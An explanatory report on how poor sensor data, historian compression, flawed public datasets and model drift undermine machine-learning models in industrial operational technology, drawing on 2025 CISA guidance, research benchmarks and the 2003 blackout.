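# Risks of AI in operational technology: poor data, central data stores and model drift

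## What is operational technology, and what does AI do in it?

Operational technology (OT) is the equipment and software that monitors and controls physical processes, such as the controllers that open valves in a waterworks, the relays that protect a substation, and the systems that run a refinery or heat an office block. NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Information technology (IT), by contrast, refers to the computers that handle a company's payroll, email and orders.

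Many plant operators now feed readings from their OT to machine-learning models, which forecast equipment failures or estimate quantities that no instrument measures continuously. Such a model can be wrong from the start because of faulty readings, or become wrong later, without any alarm, because the plant has changed. The store of readings that engineers gather to build the model is also useful to anyone who wants to damage the plant.

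### Why safety and availability come first

Restarting a frozen office computer takes a few minutes, but restarting a controller may stop the process it runs, and NIST warns that even momentary downtime may be unacceptable in OT. A failure can injure people, release hazardous material or wreck equipment. Security priorities therefore differ. An IT security programme typically puts confidentiality first, then integrity (protecting data from tampering), then availability. In OT, NIST puts safety first, followed by availability, integrity and, last, confidentiality. Putting confidentiality last suits a plant less well once copies of its data leave the site for use in an AI model.

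Availability is the share of required operating time during which a system can do its job. A pump that has to run all year (8,760 hours) but is out of order for 88 hours has an availability of 99%. Security specialists also use the word to mean timely and reliable access to information, which an operator can lose when a screen goes dark, even if the pumps keep running.

Downtime in one plant can spread to others. In an example from NIST, a power company loses the microwave link that carries its monitoring and control signals. A large generating unit goes offline, a transmission substation loses power, and the imbalance causes cascading failures across the grid, which may stop refineries and water treatment works. In a survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders at infrastructure operators by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, the mean estimate for the cost of unplanned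 downtime was $288,563 an hour, according to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026). This figure is best taken as an order of magnitude, because the vendor sells protection against such losses and a few very expensive plants can raise the mean.

Operators therefore change OT slowly. They plan outages days or weeks ahead and keep components for 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five years in IT. A new AI model often has to work with much older instruments.

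### One reading, from the sensor to the business network

Engineers commonly draw a plant's networks as a stack of levels called the Purdue model, with the physical equipment at level 0 and the company's business systems at levels 4 and 5. A pressure reading can pass through all of these levels. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies use the model in their 2025 guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

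At level 0, a sensor on a pipe turns the pressure into a signal. At level 1, a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that can stand heat, dust and electrical noise, receives the signal. *Cyber security of OT networks* (Kumar and Vardhan, 2025) describes the repeating cycle in which a PLC reads its inputs, runs its control program and sets its outputs, typically within milliseconds. If the pressure is above the set point, the target an operator or engineer has chosen, the PLC sends a command that moves a valve. The sensor, controller and valve form a control loop, which needs very little human attention. At remote sites, a remote terminal unit often collects the readings and passes them on.

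Operators monitor the process at Level 2. A spread-out system such as a pipeline or a power grid usually has supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software, which gathers readings from many field sites in one control centre. A single large site such as a refinery more often has a distributed control system. In an example from NIST, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds, and shows the values on an operator's screen. The PLC may have run its cycle hundreds of times between two polls, so the supervisory system already has only a sample of what happened.

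At level 3, which covers the whole site, the reading reaches the historian, a database that records time-stamped readings and events from a plant. According to Kumar and Vardhan, a typical historian record contains the name of the measuring point (their example is "Pressure_Valve_A1"), a timestamp, the value, its unit and a quality code, which might be good, bad or "sensor error". The record can also hold the device that supplied the value, its location and any related alarm. Historians compress this data and archive the older part, often for long periods, which makes them the obvious place to look for training data.

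The reading finally reaches levels 4 and 5, the business networks, where planners and analysts use it. A buffer network, called the demilitarised zone, often separates these from the plant networks. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot connect directly to a controller at level 1. AI makes this separation harder to maintain, because a model running in an office or a cloud needs large amounts of plant data. CISA and its partners advise operators to send the data out from the plant rather than let the AI system connect in to fetch it.

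### What the models do

Machine learning produces a model from examples instead of from rules that an engineer writes. CISA and its partners note that operators of critical infrastructure have used machine learning, along with older statistical methods, for many years. Much of the discussion concerns four uses, which differ in how easily anyone can check the result.

A soft sensor is a model that estimates a quantity that is hard to measure continuously from readings that are easy to obtain. Take a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Suppose that the laboratory analyses a sample of the product every eight hours, while thermometers and flow meters on the column report every minute. Engineers take the old laboratory results, $y$, and pair each one with the readings at the moment of sampling, $x$. Training means adjusting the model $f$ until $f(x)$ lies close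 to $y$ across all these pairs. Prediction means applying the finished model to new readings:

$$\hat{y} = f(x)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the estimated purity, and the operator gets a new estimate every minute. The next laboratory result, $y$, serves as the ground truth, the later and trusted value against which people check a prediction. The model's error is the difference $y - \hat{y}$. In this example the model makes 480 predictions between samples, and the laboratory checks one of them.

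Predictive maintenance uses a model to forecast equipment failure so that a crew can plan the repair. In a fictional example from CISA and its partners, an operator wants a warning 30 days before an industrial generator fails, and trains a model on the generator's past sensor readings and maintenance records. The operator aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The agencies warn that a model that performs badly could lead the operator to replace equipment too early. Such mistakes are hard to detect, because if the crew replaces a part after a warning, nobody finds out whether the old part would have failed.

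In anomaly detection, a model learns the pattern of normal operation and flags departures from it. A pump that draws more current than usual for the same flow may have a worn bearing or a partial blockage, even though neither the current nor the flow would trip an alarm on its own. Some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models at level 1, while other models examine SCADA data at level 2 and alert the operator to early signs of trouble. Someone has to inspect the pump to establish whether an alert was correct, so alerts that nobody follows up have no ground truth.

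Load forecasting predicts demand, most often for electricity. A grid operator might forecast tomorrow's consumption hour by hour from the weather forecast, the day of the week and recent demand, and then decide which power stations should be ready to run. Of the four uses, this is the easiest to check, because the operator can compare every hour of the forecast with meter readings a day later.

### Language models, agents and the extent of adoption

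CISA and its partners place predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, typically at levels 4 and 5, the business levels, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. At the business levels, the agencies also list AI agents, software that can take actions on its own, for improving workflows. They warn that a language model "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in OT because it can make up a plausible but false answer.

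Some organizations also use agents for security monitoring. *Honeywell: 99% expect AI to shape OT cybersecurity in next 2-3 years* (2026), by the news agency Trend, reports on a 2026 benchmark survey by Honeywell, which sells industrial control systems. In the survey, 23% of respondents had autonomous or agentic threat detection, but most of the AI still assisted human analysts.

The best recent figure for adoption in operations comes from a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 37% of organisations in the survey had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. The figure combines pilots with working systems. Its categories do not name maintenance or load forecasting, so the share of plants with some model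 in use could be higher. The survey was about AI threats, which may have drawn organisations with a prior interest in the subject. A marketing director from the security vendor OPSWAT is also a co-presenter of SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), the announcement of the results.

Other figures measure how broadly AI is used, or whether a company uses it at all. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 19% of respondents used AI across four or more operational areas, including predictive maintenance. The European Union's open-data portal, data.europa.eu, puts the share of EU enterprises using AI at 20.0% in 2025, but this covers any use anywhere in the company.

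In the SANS survey, 26% of the operational AI deployments could write data or commands back to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection. For another 26%, respondents did not know whether the AI could do this. If a model can change a set point, a wrong prediction can move a valve without a person checking it first.

### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre led the government guidance on AI in operational technology, which was published on 3 December 2025. Their co-authors were the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the national cyber security authorities of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP, several security vendors and infrastructure organisations in Australia also contributed. The guidance is voluntary, and its disclaimer states that it does not override existing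 law.

It is generally cautious. In a press release the same day, NSA (2025) urged operators to integrate AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks, and to have fail-safe mechanisms ready.

The guidance lists ten AI risks in a table, along with their impacts on OT and pointers to possible mitigations. The second row covers poor data and the danger of centralising data. The third covers model drift, in which a deployed model loses accuracy because conditions no longer match its training data.

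| Risk | How the agencies describe it | Impacts they list |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | A model can only be as effective as its training data. Good, normalised sensor data is hard to collect, especially in distributed plants. Centralising the data creates a further risk, since threat actors can use it for "a more targeted engineering impact". | Reduced OT safety and system availability |
| AI model drift | A model may lose accuracy as it meets data that its initial training data did not represent. Alterations to production processes can affect its performance. | "Increased dependencies on changes", loss of productivity, reduced OT safety and system availability |

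The agencies describe the impacts in the first row as those "from poor data quality", so the impacts column doesn't cover the danger of centralised data, even though an intruder who steals a plant's data does a different kind of harm from a sensor that reports the wrong temperature. The agencies also don't explain what "increased dependencies on changes" means. One guess is that it refers to a plant that can no longer change its process without also retraining its models.

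CISA and its partners give no measurements for either row, such as how much availability a plant loses to bad data or how fast a model's accuracy falls. They also cite no incidents, such as an intruder using an operator's central data store. The only performance figures in the 25-page document are the targets for the fictional generator.

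## What is wrong with the data that industrial plants collect?

A reading can go wrong at the sensor, on its way to the historian, inside the historian, or when an engineer turns stored readings into a training set. Some defects are easy to spot, such as a blank entry or a quality code of "bad". Others leave a number that looks normal, and a model learns from it like any other.

### At the sensor

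A thermometer with a bias of 2 °C shows 82 °C whenever the true temperature is 80 °C. Calibration drift is a bias that grows slowly. At 0.1 °C a month, a thermometer takes 20 months to reach an error of 2 °C, so no reading stands out from the one before it. A stuck sensor repeats its last value while the process changes. Noise scatters the readings around the true value.

A constant bias does a model little harm at first. Suppose that the purity of a product depends on the true temperature $T$ as $y = a + bT$, and that the thermometer shows $r = T + \delta$. A model trained on the readings learns

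$$y = (a - b\delta) + br$$

and its predictions are correct, because training has absorbed the bias into the constant. The trouble starts when a technician recalibrates the thermometer. The model still subtracts $b\delta$, so every prediction is now off by that amount, even though the instrument has improved.

Noise in sensor readings flattens the relationship that a model learns. In a simple linear regression of purity on measured temperature, if the noise variance is a quarter of the variance of the true temperature, the learned slope is only 80% of the real one. An engineer who used the model to choose a set point would underestimate how strongly purity responds to temperature.

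In *Quantifying Robustness*, Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025) simulate ten kinds of disturbance to test forecasting models. These include offsets, noise, stuck values, isolated spikes, signals whose swings shrink, and on/off signals that show an impossible state or flip back and forth between two valid ones.

### Between the sensor and the historian

If a radio link fails for an hour, the historian has no readings for that hour. Software may later fill the gap with the last known value or a straight line, which makes the hour look like a period of unusually steady operation.

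When clocks disagree, the stored data can show an effect before its cause. Suppose a valve opens at 10:00:00 and the flow rises five seconds later, but the flow meter's clock is 90 seconds slow. In the stored record, the flow rises 85 seconds before the valve opens. A model trained on this record could learn to predict the valve opening from the rise in flow, and it would fail as soon as someone corrected the clock.

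Units and names also change. When a contractor replaces a pressure gauge that reports in bar with one that reports in psi, a steady reading of 6 becomes a steady reading of 87. If the new gauge also gets a new tag (the name under which the historian stores data from a measuring point), the old series stops and a seemingly unrelated one begins.

Similar defects occur even in data that researchers prepare for publication. In *A Statistical Analysis Framework for ICS Process Datasets*, Turrin, Erba and colleagues (2020) examined several releases of data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down treatment plant in Singapore. One release corrects a column name in an earlier version. After the first release, a new status code, "2", appears for the actuators (devices, such as valves and pumps, that act on the process). The 2020 recording begins with eight hours of empty data and contains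 rows marked "Bad Input".

### How much faulty readings change a model's error

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how such faults affect forecasts on four sets of real hourly data. The set most relevant to OT comes from a wind turbine's SCADA system. Each model receives 96 hours of readings from 65 channels and forecasts the turbine's power for the next six hours.

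The researchers damaged the 96 hours of input with one fault at a time and left the true power output unchanged, so any extra error came from the fault. They tested eight faults, at strengths ranging from none to severe. At full strength, an offset moved a channel by 0.75 standard deviations, a gap wiped out half of the input window, and most of the faults affected half of the eligible channels. The score is a ratio of mean squared errors (MSE):

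$$D = \frac{\text{MSE with faulty input}}{\text{MSE with clean input}}$$

A simple forecaster that repeats the turbine's last power reading had an MSE of 0.389 on clean input. Under the fault that increased its error most, its MSE averaged 0.514 across mild and severe versions, so the ratio $D$ was 1.32.

On clean turbine data, the machine-learning models ModernTCN and DLinear were slightly more accurate than a GRU, a type of recurrent neural network. But when each model was tested with the fault that hurt its accuracy most, the GRU had the lowest error. A plant that picked its model by accuracy on clean data would therefore have picked the wrong one for days when a sensor fails. Noise generally harmed the turbine forecasts most. Missing or stuck readings did more damage to forecasts for electricity transformers and motorway traffic, where the models had to forecast every channel.

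The team also tried seven methods of making models more robust, and none helped in every case. One method, which rescales each window of input, lowered the error on clean data in two of the four datasets but raised the average worst-fault error in all of them.

All of these faults are artificial. The researchers chose their strengths to compare datasets, and did not estimate them from failures in the field. The benchmark can show that a model is fragile, but a plant needs its own fault records to find out how often its model will be wrong, and by how much.

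### What compression removes

Many data historians save space by discarding readings that seem to add nothing. The simplest rule is to store a new value only if it differs from the last stored value by more than a set amount.

Suppose that this amount is 0.5 °C, and that a valve has begun to stick, making the temperature it controls swing between 80.0 and 80.3 °C every ten minutes. No later reading differs from the last stored value by more than 0.3 °C, so the historian stores nothing more and the record is a flat line. If the last stored value is in the middle of the swing, the oscillation can grow to 1 °C from trough to peak before the historian stores another point. A model trained on this archive cannot learn that a small oscillation comes before a valve failure. An engineer cannot tell from the archive whether the temperature was steady, the valve was sticking or the thermometer was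 stuck.

Commercial historians often use a subtler method called swinging-door compression. The software marks points a distance $\Delta$ above and below a stored value. From each point it draws a line, called a door, and the two doors open just far enough to enclose each new reading. Once they have opened wider than parallel, no straight line from the stored value passes within $\Delta$ of all the readings. The software then stores the last reading before that moment and starts again from there. Later queries return the stored points joined by straight lines.

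Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, tested this method on three uncompressed flow records from BP, each with one reading every ten seconds for nearly three hours. They express the severity of compression as a factor, where 10 means that the historian keeps 100 out of 1,000 readings.

The first record contained a persistent oscillation of about 20 readings per cycle. At a compression factor of 10, the average straight segment was longer than half a cycle, so the compressed version missed some of the swings. The second came from a loop with a sticking valve, where the flow stayed level for a while and then jumped. This pattern survived compression well, so compression can preserve a large, slow symptom even if it loses a small, fast one like that in the 0.3 °C example. The third record was mostly random noise, and compression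 removed much of the randomness.

Compression also reduced the variance and shifted the mean. The mean shifted by only a small percentage of the standard deviation, but even that can matter because engineers look for small differences between mean flows to find leaks. Two of the records also began to look non-linear when compressed by a factor of 4, which engineers may take as a sign of a faulty valve.

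Thornhill and colleagues suggest that engineers may use data with a factor of up to 3, "with caution". This rule of thumb is based on three records, and many archives may far exceed it. In an industrial archive from Celanese Canada, only five of 21 tags had a factor of 3 or less, and the highest was 93.8.

The same paper gives a test for compression that needs only the reconstructed readings $z_i$. On a straight line, the second difference is zero:

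$$z_{i+1} - 2z_i + z_{i-1} = 0$$

If $N$ readings give $n$ differences of zero, the compression factor is about $N/(N-n)$. Ten readings with six zeros give 10/4, or 2.5. The estimate is too low if someone has exported the data at a longer interval than the original. An engineer can run this test before training a model, but the test can't recover the missing readings.

Plants still compress data, although storage is much cheaper than in 2004, when the paper already mentioned newer historians that store uncompressed data. *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems* (Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Saudi Aramco, describes compression as frequent practice. In its simulations, swinging-door compression kept 331 of 1,000 vibration readings but only 32 of 1,000 temperature readings.

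They then trained seven kinds of model on raw and on compressed data. On vibration, the mean absolute error of XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, rose from 0.43 to 0.48, while linear regression stayed at 0.46. On temperature, the error of a classical time-series model called ARMA tripled from 0.23 to 0.70, but that of linear regression fell from 0.20 to 0.04. (The preprint's table of percentage changes shows some squared errors getting worse where the raw values improve, so the raw values are the safer guide.)

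The researchers suggest that compression may have filtered out noise. The error may also be low because they scored the models against compressed readings, which follow the historian's straight lines and are easy to predict. In that case, the models would have learned to predict these lines, and the low error would be weak evidence of how well they predict the real temperature.

### What the training set lacks

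A plant can have billions of readings and still have very few examples of what a model should predict. Suppose a site has ten identical pumps, each of which fails once in five years. With one reading a minute from each pump, five years of data contain about 26 million readings and ten failures. Those ten may include worn bearings, leaking seals and burnt-out motors, which leaves only a handful of examples of each. Replacing parts before they fail reduces the number of examples further.

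*From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (Fink, Nejjar and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for predicting equipment failure, lists scarce labels and missing examples of faulty or worn equipment among the persistent obstacles. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "bearing failed". The review discusses simulating the failures as one remedy, although the model then inherits any mistake in the simulator.

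The labels can also be wrong. A maintenance record may carry the date on which a technician closed the job, days after the fault began, in which case the model learns that the faulty days were healthy. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, point out that missing labels and misaligned event times can place readings from an attack in the data that a detector treats as normal. (An intruder could do the same on purpose.)

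*DAMADICS*, a public dataset from a Polish sugar factory, covers 25 days in 2001, during which engineers induced faults in three actuators. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) discards the first 10,800 readings of its training set because the system looked much less stable there, possibly because of an earlier fault. The start of the test set also looks unstable on several channels, although the records show no anomaly at that time. An alarm there would count as a false positive even though it may be correct.

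Data on safety-related edge cases, the rare situations in which a plant comes close to an accident, is especially scarce. CISA and its partners list the difficulty of capturing these cases as a data quality problem. Nobody can ethically overheat a working reactor to collect examples, and a model trained without examples of such a situation has no basis for a good prediction when one occurs.

Normal operation may also cover a narrow range. If a plant has run at 90% of capacity for two years, its data contain little about how it behaves at 60%, however many readings there are. In the data from WADI, a water distribution test plant, about a quarter of the 123 channels hardly change in normal operation, according to *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026).

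### Do public datasets have the same problems?

Few companies publish their process data, so researchers develop and compare models on a few public datasets. If these datasets are poor, the accuracy figures in research papers are a less reliable guide to how well the models would work in real plants.

Turrin and colleagues examined three datasets: SWaT, WADI and BATADAL, which comes from a simulated water network. Each has a training set from normal operation and a test set that includes attacks. The researchers removed the attacks from the test sets and checked whether each sensor's normal readings had the same distribution in the training and test sets.

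They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each sensor, let $F_A(x)$ be the share of training readings at or below $x$, and $F_B(x)$ the same share in the test set. The score is the largest gap between the two:

$$\text{K-S} = \sup_x |F_A(x) - F_B(x)|$$

If 30% of the training readings but 70% of the test readings are below 5 bar, the score is at least 0.4. A sensor passed if its score was below 0.20 and the p-value was above 0.05. The score is more informative than the p-value, which is of doubtful use here because the test assumes independent readings and each reading from a plant resembles the one before it.

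The team also compared "system states", meaning combinations of actuator positions such as "pump 1 on, pump 2 off, valve 3 open". Finally, they repeated the K-S test within each state that both sets shared, and averaged the scores for each sensor. The results for the first release of each dataset are as follows:

| Dataset | Sensors that passed | Test-set states also found in training | Sensors that passed within shared states |
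|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 6 of 25 | 53% | 0 of 25 |
| WADI | 69 of 84 | 83% | 18 of 84 |
| BATADAL | 30 of 31 | 97% | 10 of 31 |

In SWaT, most sensors behaved differently in the training and test sets even when the plant was not under attack. A detector that treats any departure from its training data as suspicious will raise false alarms on such data. BATADAL did best of the three datasets, probably because it came from a simulator, but that also makes it the least like data from a physical plant.

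Turrin and colleagues suggest several causes for the differences in SWaT, including changed control logic and worn sensors. They also observed that the plant stayed unstable long after an attack, when the data was already labelled normal. They recommend a separate label, "System unstable", and ask dataset designers to publish the control settings for each recording. An earlier comparison, *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019), had also found large differences in many SWaT features and almost none in BATADAL.

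Later researchers have criticised these datasets more than they have repaired them. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) argues that SWaT and WADI share the flaws of other popular datasets, including mislabelled events and an unrealistic density of anomalies. About 12% of SWaT's test readings come from attacks, far more than an operator would expect. *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024) says researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark. It bases this on a personal communication and one other paper, so the counts by Turrin and colleagues are better evidence of the problem.

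*On the Elements of Datasets for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (2022) also found most published datasets poorly documented, and almost none covered system failures. According to *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021), hardly any paper that uses SWaT states which version it used. Even the length of a recording can be unclear. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) gives 449,920 readings for the SWaT test set, which comes from four days of attacks. Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues describe 449,919 readings as seven days of continuous recording, although seven days at one reading a second would give 604,800.

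SWaT and WADI remain standard benchmarks in 2026, and some recent studies work around the mismatch. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* drops the first 2% of SWaT's normal record, when the plant was warming up, and takes its normal test examples from the last 20% of the same record. This gives cleaner data but removes the change in normal behaviour that makes SWaT difficult. The paper's results are therefore likely to be better than they would be in a plant that changes between training and use.

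Researchers also disagree about which sensors to keep. Turrin and colleagues suggest considering removing sensors whose distribution differs between the two sets, to avoid false alarms. Ozbek and colleagues remove seven SWaT columns that never change. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* keeps WADI's nearly constant channels because attacks show up in them. This last argument is persuasive for a real plant, because the data from a spare pump that never runs in normal operation hardly changes, yet the pump's unexpected start may be the only sign of trouble.

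### Why cleaning needs people who know the plant

Suppose a water company wants to train one model on data from three pumping stations. The first stores pressure in bar every ten seconds. The second stores it in psi, and only when it changes. The third uses kilopascals and local time, so its clock jumps by an hour twice a year. The same pressure appears as 6, 87 and 600 in the three records. Before training, the company has to find these differences, convert the units, align the clocks and decide how to fill the second station's gaps.

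CISA and its partners attribute much of this difficulty to the separation of OT and IT networks, the number of suppliers, and proprietary protocols and formats. Older equipment often lacks a standard data format. An analyst at head office may need one supplier's software to read a file and another supplier's manual to interpret a status code.

Software can catch physically impossible values. Faqehi and colleagues give the example of a boiler whose temperature appears to rise from 0 to 100 °C in two seconds. Errors that look plausible are harder to detect. A flow of zero for six hours could mean a dead meter, a closed valve or a planned cleaning, and each calls for different treatment of the data. The operator who was on shift may know at once which it was, but the historian may have no record of it. The agencies therefore call OT operators' expertise necessary for building a good dataset.

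Without that knowledge, cleaning can remove the most useful readings. A filter that deletes extreme values will delete both faulty spikes and the readings from the few minutes before a real breakdown. The second version of WADI, which was meant to fix problems in the first, has about 35% fewer rows. Turrin and colleagues found that the clean-up had deleted every occurrence of one value from one sensor. The people who ran the plant would have to judge whether that value was an error or a rare state of the plant.

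## How does poor data reduce availability?

A faulty reading reduces availability only through how people or machines respond to it. A maintenance crew may stop a sound pump, or leave one running that is about to break. A control system may push a process towards its limits until a protective device shuts it down. Operators may also lose patience with an AI tool's bad warnings and switch it off, so they miss the good ones too.

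Availability depends on how long equipment runs between stops and how long each stop lasts. If $U$ is the average running time and $D$ the average length of a stop, then

$$A = \frac{U}{U + D}$$

Bad data can shorten $U$ by causing extra stops and lengthen $D$ by sending the repair crew after the wrong fault. If a machine runs for 990 hours between stops and each stop takes 20 hours instead of 10, availability falls from 99% to 98%. CISA and its partners list longer recovery times as one effect of models whose reasoning nobody can follow, because errors in those models are hard to diagnose.

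### False alarms that stop sound machines

The numbers in this example are invented. A plant monitors 100 machines for ten months, which makes 1,000 machine-months, and 10 of those months contain a failure. A model catches 9 of the 10 failures. It also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 990 machine-months, or 49.5 times on average. After every alarm, real or false, a crew stops the machine for 8 hours to inspect it. Each failure caught in time saves 72 hours of downtime. The net gain in hours is

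$$9 \times 72 - (9 + 49.5) \times 8 = 648 - 468 = 180$$

Now suppose that noisy data doubles the false-alarm rate to 10%, and that the model still catches nine failures:

$$9 \times 72 - (9 + 99) \times 8 = 648 - 864 = -216$$

The plant now loses 216 hours by using the model. The break-even point is a false-alarm rate of about 7.3%.

A small amount of noise can double the rate of false alarms. Suppose the model turns each machine's readings into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. If the scores of healthy machines follow a bell curve and 5% of them lie above the threshold, noise that widens their spread by 28% puts 10% above it.

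In the agencies' fictional generator case, the operator wants to reduce downtime by 25%. The invented plant also reaches that target with clean data. If each of its ten failures would have stopped a machine for 72 hours, the plant would have lost 720 hours without the model, and the 180 hours it saves are a quarter of that. With the noisy data, downtime rises by 30%. Both cases are made up, so neither is evidence of how much downtime predictive maintenance saves in practice. To calculate that from real figures, a plant needs a log of every alarm, how long each inspection stopped the machine, and what the crew found.

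The length of the inspection affects availability as much as the false-alarm rate does. If a technician can check a machine with a hand-held vibration meter while it runs, a false alarm takes labour but causes no downtime, and the plant keeps all 648 hours at either rate. False alarms reduce availability most for equipment that a crew has to stop, cool and open to check the alarm.

### Failures that the model misses

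Suppose the thermometer on a bearing sticks at 60 °C while the bearing heats to 110 °C. The model receives a normal reading and raises no alarm. The bearing seizes during production, perhaps with no spare in the warehouse. The invented plant loses 64 hours for each missed failure, because a warning would have saved 72 hours and the inspection would have taken 8. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a plant whose model caught only six of the ten failures would lose 12 more hours than it would with no model.

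With noisy data, reducing false alarms means missing more failures. An engineer can bring the false-alarm rate back down from 10% to 5% by raising the threshold, but some failing machines will then score below it. If their scores have the same bell-shaped spread as those of healthy machines, the model catches about eight failures instead of nine, and the net gain is 116 hours. This is far better than losing 216 hours, but more than a third less than the original gain.

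These calculations compare using the model with doing nothing, but most plants already check their equipment in some way. Many have a technician who walks round, listens to the pumps and feels the bearings. If a plant cancels those rounds because it has a model, it can miss failures that the technician would have noticed. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety-related information when the AI fails to detect it, and may lose the skills to run equipment without it.

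### Settings that trip a protection system

A protection system, or interlock, shuts equipment down when a measurement passes a fixed limit. It usually has its own sensors and works independently of the controller that runs the process. A model that chooses set points can cause a shutdown without being connected to the interlock.

In another invented case, a reactor has an interlock that trips at 200 °C. The set point is 190 °C and the temperature normally swings by 6 °C either way, so it peaks at 196 °C. A technician recalibrates a flow meter, and a soft sensor trained on the old readings begins to underestimate the purity of the product. An optimiser that uses this estimate raises the set point to 195 °C to compensate. The next swing would peak at 201 °C, so the interlock stops the reactor. If a restart takes 12 hours, three such trips a year cause 36 hours of downtime, or about 0.4% of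 the year.

An engineer can prevent this by limiting the range of set points the optimiser can choose. With a ceiling of 192 °C, the temperature would peak at 198 °C however wrong the purity estimate was, but the plant would lose some of the gain from optimisation.

CISA and its partners advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI updates control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to decide when a person should step in. The advice applies to many existing systems, because about a quarter of the operational AI deployments in the SANS survey could write to control systems.

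### Tools that operators ignore or switch off

In the invented plant, a false-alarm rate of 5% means that only 9 of 58.5 alarms are real, or roughly one in six or seven. At 10%, one alarm in twelve is real. Only 1% of machine-months contain a failure, so even a low false-alarm rate across the healthy ones produces more false alarms than real ones.

In the agencies' generator case, false alarms must be "rare", come with context and not tire the operators. The agencies don't put a number on "rare". In the invented plant, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be real. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. This is the right comparison, but it is easy to skip when a supplier quotes a single accuracy figure.

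An operator can reasonably ignore a tool when only one in twelve of its alarms is real. On the invented numbers, ignoring every alarm leaves the plant no worse off than having no model, while obeying every alarm loses it 216 hours. But operators who have learned to dismiss the alarms may keep doing so after someone has repaired the data. CISA and its partners also warn that alarm errors distract operators and add to their mental load, which can lead to further mistakes. Time spent on a false alarm also takes operators away from the many other alarms in a control room.

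### The state estimator in the 2003 blackout

Bad data led a grid operator's staff to switch off part of a monitoring tool on the day of one of North America's largest blackouts. The tool used a conventional calculation based on the physics of the grid rather than machine learning, but like many AI models, it depended on live data.

On 14 August 2003 an estimated 50 million people in the north-eastern and midwestern United States and Ontario lost power, some for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) cites estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the cost in the United States. The blackout began in the Ohio network of FirstEnergy, a utility. FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), monitored the wider grid and was supposed to warn of trouble.

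MISO used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements from part of a grid with a model of the whole network to estimate the voltages and power flows everywhere. A second program, contingency analysis, then calculates what would happen if another line or generator failed. Grid operators aim to run the grid so that losing any single element would not overload the rest.

The estimator needs data on which lines are in service. Suppose two identical lines run side by side and carry 600 MW in total. One trips, so the meters show 600 MW on one line and nothing on the other. If the network model still has both lines in service, it splits the power equally, with 300 MW on each, and no set of voltages can reproduce the readings. The estimator either fails to find a solution or gives one with a large error.

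This happened to MISO twice in one afternoon:

| Time (EDT) | State of MISO's tools | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15–13:07 | No usable result at first, then a good estimate at 13:00 and a contingency analysis at 13:07 | The model showed a 230 kV line in Indiana as in service when it was out |
| 13:07–14:40 | Not running automatically | An analyst had switched off the five-minute trigger to find the fault, and forgot to switch it back on |
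| 14:40–15:41 | No solution until staff corrected the model | The model showed the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio as in service, though it had tripped at 14:02 |
| 15:41–16:04 | Working again, and fully automatic by 16:04 | Staff were returning the tools to normal operation |

In both cases, nobody had yet set up the automatic link to send the line's status to the estimator. The Task Force concluded that the tools were effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. The cascade of failures began about two minutes later.

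Wrong line data accounts directly for only about half of those 229 minutes, and the forgotten trigger for most of the rest. But the wrong data mattered most when the grid was in danger. FirstEnergy's system could withstand the loss of any single element until 15:05, when it lost the Harding–Chamberlin line. MISO's estimator could not solve then because of the Stuart–Atlanta error. The contingency analysis did not run until 15:41, the same minute FirstEnergy lost its third major line.

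The loss of the Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's network. According to the Task Force, it mattered to the blackout only because it contributed to the estimator's failure.

The estimator was only one cause of the blackout. The Task Force grouped the causes under four headings and placed the estimator under the last, the failure of the grid's reliability organisations to give effective support. The other three were FirstEnergy's poor understanding of the weaknesses in its own system, its operators' failure to notice that conditions were getting worse, and its failure to trim trees. All three major lines that FirstEnergy lost between 15:05 and 15:41 had touched overgrown trees, and one of them, Harding–Chamberlin, was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it failed.

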